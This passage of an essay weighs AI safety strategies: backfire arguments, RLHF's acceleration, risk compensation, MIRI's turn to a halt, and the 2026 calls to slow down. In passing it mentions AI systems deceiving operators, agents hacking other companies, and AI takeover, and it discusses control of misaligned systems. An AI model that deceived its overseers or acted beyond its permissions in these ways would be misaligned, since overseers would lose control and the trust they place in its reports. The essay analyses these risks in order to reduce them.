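4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the measures. "Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so it can fall far short of extinction. The argument doesn't cover ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time. *AI safety* (2025), the published version, claims only in its abstract that "certain AI safety measures" may increase the risk. The philosophers offer the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects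 the conclusion has to decide which premise is false.

Suppose a system without safety measures would fail early and do 10 units of harm. With the measures, any failure would come later, when the system was more powerful, and would do 100 units. If the measures prevented failure 80% of the time, the expected harm would be 20% of 100, or 20 units, double the harm without them. They would have to prevent failure at least 90% of the time to avoid increasing the expected harm.

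Optimists deny that failure is certain, but Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because AI will be more powerful by the time the next one happens. Safety therefore has to improve faster than the danger grows. To keep expected harm to at most 10 units, safety measures must prevent a late failure at least 99% of the time if it would do 1,000 units of harm, and at least 99.9% of the time if it would do 10,000.

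They doubt that anyone can keep this up. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, rules or equipment. Safety also takes precision, and hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, whereas doing damage takes no precision. People might use AI to improve safety, but if its powers to protect and to harm stay roughly balanced, harm will sometimes get ahead, and even a brief lapse could then be disastrous.

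These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but the argument works only if failure is certain. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they are considering possible alignment failures over thousands of years. A constant 1% chance of failure each year would make failure almost certain over 1,000 years. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year until it reaches 0.01%, where human error stops it from falling further, the total chance of failure over 1,000 years is only about 11%.

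People could also limit the damage from failures they can't prevent. Cappelen and colleagues think this is even harder than prevention, just as flattening the ripples in a pond takes far more control than throwing the rock that made them. They add that such measures might make the timing of failures more variable, which would raise the average harm if damage grows more and more steeply the later a failure comes. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure in year 5 would then do 25 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 would do 34 units on average.

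However, they concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall. In the example, measures that cut the harm of a late failure from 100 units to 9 would be worthwhile even if they never prevented a failure. Much real safety work, including monitoring and reliable shutdown, aims partly to limit damage.

The argument is weakest where it considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though the first attack to succeed would then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They reply that nobody can be so sure about later AI disasters, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

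The result therefore depends heavily on what people do after a small failure. Let q be the chance that the 100-unit failure still happens after the 10-unit one. Without the measures, the expected harm is 10 + 100q, so the measures are worthwhile if p is at least 0.9 − q. The 90% threshold is correct only if the small failure always prevents the large one, so that q is 0. If q is 50%, the measures need to work only 40% of the time.

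Cappelen and colleagues argue that if chalk does harm on one climb, it does harm on every later climb too. But this assumes the climber can't get higher without chalk. AI companies make their systems more powerful every year with or without new safety methods, so later failures could be worse anyway. Companies responded to the incidents of July 2026 by pausing some of their work, but OpenAI had to pause again in September. These incidents were far milder than anything Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure, but they suggest q is well above zero.

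The example also gives no value to delay. If the measures postpone failure by ten years, people get ten more years of life and of whatever good AI does, and researchers get ten more years to find something better. Cappelen and colleagues worry that the measures could instead bring the final disaster sooner, because AI that seems safe may attract more funding, which would speed up progress.

### Making AI more useful

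Some safety research has probably attracted investment in this way, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made chatbots easier to sell. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guessed that his work there on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

He thought the benefits were larger. More ambitious safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, build on RLHF, and researchers learn more from using a basic method than from speculating about how it will fail. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen once people had systems that were close to dangerous. Avoiding RLHF might slow progress for a while, but people would then underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be more abrupt once they realized it.

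A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the harm was much greater. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least 4 to 8 weeks.

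They disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that training the model on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought behaved too badly to be a viable product. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess, so the example is weak evidence.

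Safety research can do more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks. Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point (an invented figure). Each lost week then raises the risk by about 0.02 points. In the earlier example, raising T by one point lowered the risk by 0.04 points, so a project that did this would break even if it brought dangerous AI forward by two weeks. With a shift of only a few days, the project would be clearly worthwhile. With a shift of eight weeks, it would do about four times as much harm as good.

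Christiano had a good reply to this sort of calculation. In 2018 very few people were working to reduce the risk, so if RLHF drew the world's attention to AI a week sooner, the week lost was one in which little useful work was being done. Losing a week in 2026 would mean losing more useful work.

Most safety projects probably speed up AI much less than RLHF did, because few improve products so much. Christiano thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models at all. He also denied that work on RLHF is automatically good, and thought each project needed an argument that it would help with an important failure.

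### Reassurance and risk-taking

Safety work can also change how much risk a company takes. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. A new method lowers the real chance from 20% to 12%, but because the tests miss some failures, the company thinks it is 4%. If the company had correctly estimated 20% before, it would have held the system back. Now it releases a system with a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if a reckless company would have released the system anyway, the same method lowers the chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points.

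Some people similarly object that RLHF covers up bad behaviour and removes the pressure to find deeper solutions. Christiano replied that researchers can still train and study models without RLHF. He also doubted that superficial problems would force companies to find deep solutions, since they could cover up most of these problems in cruder ways. His reply works well for problems with easy cosmetic fixes, but it is weaker when a new safety method is the only thing that makes a dangerous product look acceptable.

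Even accurate reassurance can do harm if it leads people to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect now called risk compensation. Many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) uses a simple model to show when it could be large.

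In his model, people outside an AI company do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it puts on life without the new AI. It therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

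The company does best to choose C = S − k, or to deploy nothing if S is less than k. The chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)) whenever the company deploys anything. If k is zero, this is always about 37%, because the company offsets every improvement in safety by building something more capable. If k is positive, more safety work makes survival less likely once the company starts to deploy.

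Here are the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a maximum useful level of 3:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 40 | 39 | 38% | 3 | 93% |

Once the company reaches the limit where more capability gains it nothing, additional safety work makes survival more likely again. Trammell thinks air travel followed this pattern. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But after aircraft became safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

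A reader replied that the effect requires "meaningful restraint". If companies are already going as fast as they can, better safety can't make them go faster, so safety work only helps. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024 but thought that this could change. It has begun to change, as companies held back systems and training runs over safety in 2026. He expects that companies will usually offset only part of the safety gain, partly because they take time to respond. His model shows that safety work could backfire, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

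Competition makes the effects harder to predict. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of several rival developers in which a safety breakthrough can fail to make AI safer because developers respond by taking more risks. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often make it worse. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules can also reduce safety if they apply only to companies adapting a general-purpose model for particular uses, while suitable standards for both those companies and the model's creator can improve it.

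Other assumptions about developers give more hopeful results. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that limit stays fixed, they get more protection from methods that reduce usefulness less. Reducing the sacrifice needed for safety also helped in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where teams choose how careful to be but not how capable they are. The disagreement is about whether developers use better safety methods to reduce danger or to build more ambitious systems. Records of their release decisions could help settle it.

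### Solving the problems everyone can see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) describes another way good research might do harm. It calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow a system's release while they can see that a legible problem is unsolved, but they may well allow it if the remaining problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Solving the legible problems therefore brings release forward and leaves less time to solve the others.

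Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, and a company will release its system as soon as someone solves a visible one. If the visible problem takes five years to solve, researchers have a 41% chance of solving the hidden one before the release. If extra research on the visible problem cuts that time to two years, the chance falls to 19%.

Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Most AI companies already see an AI's willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons as a problem. Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the concentration of power after AGI and the danger that AI systems will be too poor at philosophy to help with safety research or avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes.

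Several readers doubted that leaders would stop for a visible problem. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if they had clearly been shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to Dai, since OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a failure that its own tests had revealed. If a researcher had fixed that failure, OpenAI might have released the model with any faults that nobody had noticed.

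This makes it hard to combine all the objections to safety research. If companies ignore visible problems, A is low, but solving those problems doesn't bring release forward. If companies wait for solutions, Dai's worry is serious, but A is higher than pessimists think. A critic can believe that companies differ, but can't assume that the same company will both ignore safety research and wait for its results.

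Dai's argument has other limits. As he acknowledges, Christiano could reply that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can make progress on a hidden one, such as aligning much stronger models. Dai would then ask whether researchers should work on even less visible problems instead. Another reader pointed out that many problems are partly visible and that working on them is a good way to make them clearer. Scarce talent could also go to obscure problems that people have neglected for good reason. Dai gives a strong reason to look for hidden problems but a weaker one to leave visible problems unsolved, because a visible problem could also cause a catastrophe if a company decided not to wait for a solution.

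### Questions to ask before starting a project

Researchers can't rule out every way in which a project might backfire, but they can investigate the likeliest ones:

1. What will developers do without this work? If they would release the system anyway, making it safer is a gain. If they would hold it back, a partial solution could be worse than none.
2. Who else would do it, and how soon? If a company would produce the same method six months later to improve its products, the project mostly moves both the benefit and the harm forward by six months.
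3. Which systems will it make safer? Because of risk compensation, Trammell prefers work on systems that companies are about to deploy anyway to work that mainly makes it safer to deploy much more capable ones. He notes that there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that fewer people may be doing so.
4. Which failures will remain, and how will the people who decide on release find out about them? A researcher can publish the failures that a method misses along with its successes, and ask outsiders to look for more.
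5. Will it remove a warning that people need? Researchers can sometimes reproduce a failure in a controlled test and show it to companies and regulators before they publish a way to suppress it.
6. How much will it help people who only want more capable AI? If it could help them a great deal, researchers can share the results with a few developers first, or study the failure without publishing the technique.
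7. What result would make the researchers stop? They should write this down before they begin, while they have no results to defend and nobody's salary depends on the answer.

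## Choosing between technical research, policy work and a halt

A project can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong choice, because the same people and money might achieve more elsewhere. The risk of failure therefore matters only in comparison with the alternatives. A 94% chance of failure is no reason to drop safety research if the alternative has a 99% chance of failure and would achieve no more if it succeeded.

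MIRI, the institute Karnofsky refused to recommend in 2012, later accepted much of the objection. Its leaders concluded that technical research, including their own, would very probably fail, so they turned to political advocacy to try to stop anyone from building machines more intelligent than people.

### How MIRI lost confidence in its research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it made the first cuts to its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021.

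On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Although the title was an April Fool's joke, his pessimism was sincere. He imagined a researcher at DeepMind who examines a network and warns that it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, but nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't do this. They can't be certain the warning is right, and rivals are close behind, so they carry on. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Yudkowsky expected another company to destroy the world about a year later.

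He still thought people should keep trying. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to his post, summarises his advice as maximising the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling earns one point of "dignity". Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% therefore counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. This may encourage people who believe that survival needs many improvements, each of which multiplies the odds. But it is a poor guide to choosing between causes, because the smaller increase saves 830,000 people in expectation and the larger one about 1.4 billion. Still, extreme pessimism about survival doesn't by itself make the work a waste of money. Even the smaller increase would be a good buy at $1 billion, since the health charity in the earlier comparison would save about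 286,000 people for that price.

The reply accepts the pessimism but objects to the talk of dying. It borrows the idea of an "out" from card games, where it means a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should play as though that card were coming, because nothing else can help. Garfinkel similarly advises planning for cases that people can influence. Yudkowsky had warned in his post that people who assume away one unwelcome fact rarely stop there. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a future with a 0.8% chance of happening.

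MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said the staff had less hope of finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also underestimated how seriously other people would take the danger. When Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

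Bourgon wrote that political efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This is the right kind of argument, because it compares two poor chances instead of rejecting one for being poor. However, its evidence about research is weak. MIRI's failures show a good deal about its own methods but much less about other people's, and Bourgon was writing before most of the experiments in which researchers measured and reduced deception in capable models.

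### Is a halt more achievable?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for the general public. They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone, whichever country or company built it. If they are right, nobody gains by winning the race to build one, so every government has a selfish reason to stop the race.

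*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, accepts that some governments might not be persuaded and might go ahead. It therefore calls for monitoring and strict enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. Training the strongest systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. The supplement also includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant as an illustration because its drafters are not experts in international law. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

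One advantage of a halt over alignment research is that it doesn't depend on a scientific discovery that may be out of reach, because governments already know how to ban things and inspect factories. It also has some public support. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, note that the book won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in the House.

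Attention and poll answers are a long way from a treaty, however. Jeremie Harris co-runs Gladstone AI, which wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. In Shapira's interview, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he called a treaty a "non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He expects the American and Chinese leaders to negotiate only after an AI disaster, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. Even then, he said, no existing technology would let Americans confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

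A halt also has to last. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expresses the hope that governments will stop frontier development "for a very long time". If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, and the yearly risk might grow as developers learned to train powerful systems on fewer chips. In one discouraging precedent, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014, then lifted the pause three years later. That pause affected only one country's grants, in a field with far less money at stake than AI.

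A short halt after a frightening accident now looks more achievable than the complete theory of alignment that MIRI once hoped for, but a worldwide halt that begins before any disaster and lasts for decades looks at least as difficult as that theory. It is fairer to compare a halt with the best current research, which has made more progress than MIRI's did.

A halt doesn't remove the need for research unless it is permanent. MIRI doesn't want a permanent halt, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will first find ways to make humans more intelligent, and that these more intelligent humans will solve alignment. Let H be the chance of a halt long enough to make a real difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra time would raise T to 60% and A to 70%. The chance of success would then be 42% after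 a halt, compared with 6% without one, so each percentage point added to H would raise the overall chance by 0.36 points. If the extra time raised neither T nor A, a halt would give people more years of life, but the danger would be the same when it ended.

### Why political work needs technical work

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented from the new strategy in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI could do better than others, and wanted it to work on safety standards and on how to regulate AI using measurements. She also expected experimental evidence to do more to persuade scientific advisers and company decision-makers than philosophical arguments would do to persuade the public. The need for research on standards and measurement is hard to dispute, because a law against releasing dangerous models is of little use if inspectors have no test to tell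 them from safe ones. Checking whether China has stopped also requires technology that is still missing, and engineers could work on it long before anyone signs a treaty.

Somebody must also decide when a halt can end. In the comments on MIRI's fuller treaty proposal, *New report: An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one reader complained that it had no exit plan. The reply was that the treaty's international governing body could relax the rules once developers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. Another commenter thought a safety case could rest on control, or measures that keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Both proposals depend on researchers having spent the halt learning how to make and check such cases. If they haven't, the governing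 body will face the same decision as before, under more pressure to let development resume.

Research is also a fallback if politics fails. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical approach in case current methods fail completely. According to the introduction to his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he thinks building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% risk of an AI takeover (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He believes companies should probably slow down now, so that the world has the security and governance it needs to slow down more sharply later. But he argues that "just shut it down" is more difficult than it sounds. He sees no conflict between wanting a slowdown and doing research that might be needed if there isn't one.

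Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's pessimism in *Success without dignity*. He thought there was more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align with fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to find faults in others. Large numbers of these systems could then do safety research or help demonstrate the danger to governments. He expected the result to look terrible up close, with tests that companies could game and reckless people in the best laboratories, but he thought flawed safeguards would still prevent some harm.

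If Karnofsky is right that doom is uncertain, alignment research, standards and better security all help, because the same improvement in the odds adds many percentage points to the chance of survival. If Yudkowsky is right that doom is nearly assured, most such improvements add almost nothing. Karnofsky granted that his story was vague and that AI might outgrow its supervisors too quickly for it to work. Still, he needs much less evidence to show that doom is uncertain than Yudkowsky needs to show that it is nearly assured.

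### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were not yet calling for a slowdown. Their request is close to MIRI's proposal for an off switch.

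Sam Altman had begun to say something similar. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower gains in capability. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

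Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

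The task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying out the voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these steps limits how fast a company may train a more capable model.

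American officials who dislike such limits often say they would let China overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. They train on the outputs of American models, for example, and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for starting with American rules and extending them to other countries later. This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it doesn't justify a long halt by one country, because even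 a 14-month lead would eventually run out.

Safety advocates also disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants people to prepare for its failure too. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarises his argument that urging careful companies to stop and their employees to resign makes a global pause slightly more likely, but leaves the race to people who care less about safety. If H is 5%, the earlier figures give an overall chance of success of 7.8%. A wave of resignations that raised H to 6% but cut the chance of success without a halt from 6% to 5% would lower the total to 7.2%. If it cut that chance only to 5.8%, the total would rise to 8.0%. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander has the balance wrong, and that anyone helping to build something that might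 kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes an option that avoids much of the loss. A leading company could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. It would keep its researchers and its income. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really slowed down, and Irving doubts that companies are good at acting on such evidence.

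### Other causes

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still think other causes deserve the money more. The best argument for this is that health charities can measure what they achieve. A person who gave $50,000 a year to such a charity for 30 years would save about 430 lives at $3,500 each. In the earlier invented example, one more researcher in a field of 1,024 lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 600,000, which saves roughly 13,000 people in expectation. That is about 30 times as many, but the figures for research are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of 30.

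Money also moves between causes more easily than people do. A nurse who runs vaccination programmes well would probably be a mediocre alignment researcher, and the health programme would lose a good nurse. A foundation with billions can fund the best projects in both fields, and should switch to health once the remaining AI projects would do less good than spending the same money on mosquito nets.

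Townhall's article proposes that AI developers commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, up from what it says is less than 40% now, and put AI to work on curing cancer. This would take resources mainly from the race to build more capable systems, so it would compete little with safety research. Soares has similarly called for governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI while researchers concentrate on specialised uses such as cancer research, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. But Townhall's fixed share would restrain developers only briefly. If a company cut development from 60% of its computing power to 25%, development would be back to its original amount once the company's total computing power reached 2.4 times its current level.

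### A worked choice

Suppose T is 30%, A is 20% and the chance of success after a halt is 42%. Raising T by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the chance of success, raising A by one point adds 0.3, and raising H by one point adds 0.36. Campaigning for a halt would help most if all three were equally easy to change, but they rarely are for any one person.

Each cell in the following table shows how far a career would move T, A or H, in thousandths of a percentage point, multiplied by what that movement is worth. All the figures are invented, and H starts close to zero.

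| Reader | Technical research (T) | Getting methods adopted (A) | Campaigning for a halt (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 |
| Former adviser to a legislator | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Researcher who puts A at 2% | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.21 |
| Researcher who puts T at 1% and thinks a career moves it a tenth as far | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21 |

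For the first two readers, the choice depends on their skills. The third doubts that companies will use safety methods, so technical research loses most of its value to her even though she is good at it. But she doesn't have to become a lobbyist. If she built tests that regulators could use, or made an existing method cheaper to run, she might move A by three thousandths of a point instead of one thousandth, which would be worth 0.9.

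The last reader's views are close to MIRI's, and a halt is the best choice for him. This depends on his belief that extra time would make alignment far easier. If he thought a halt would raise T to only 6%, the chance of success after a halt would be about 4%, campaigning would be worth 0.02, and research would again be the better choice. He might still prefer a halt because it would give everyone more years of life.

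Evidence that changes one of these numbers is a reason to change your choice. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors in automated safety research, T would be lower for the strongest systems and the case for a halt would be stronger. The value of A would rise if an auditor under the White House accord found a serious fault and the company delayed a profitable model because of it, and fall if companies missed the January deadlines without consequences. A successful trial in which American and Chinese inspectors verified what each other's data centres were doing would be the best reason yet to raise H. If a year of your own serious research has produced nothing that other researchers use, the 4 in the first row is probably too high for you.
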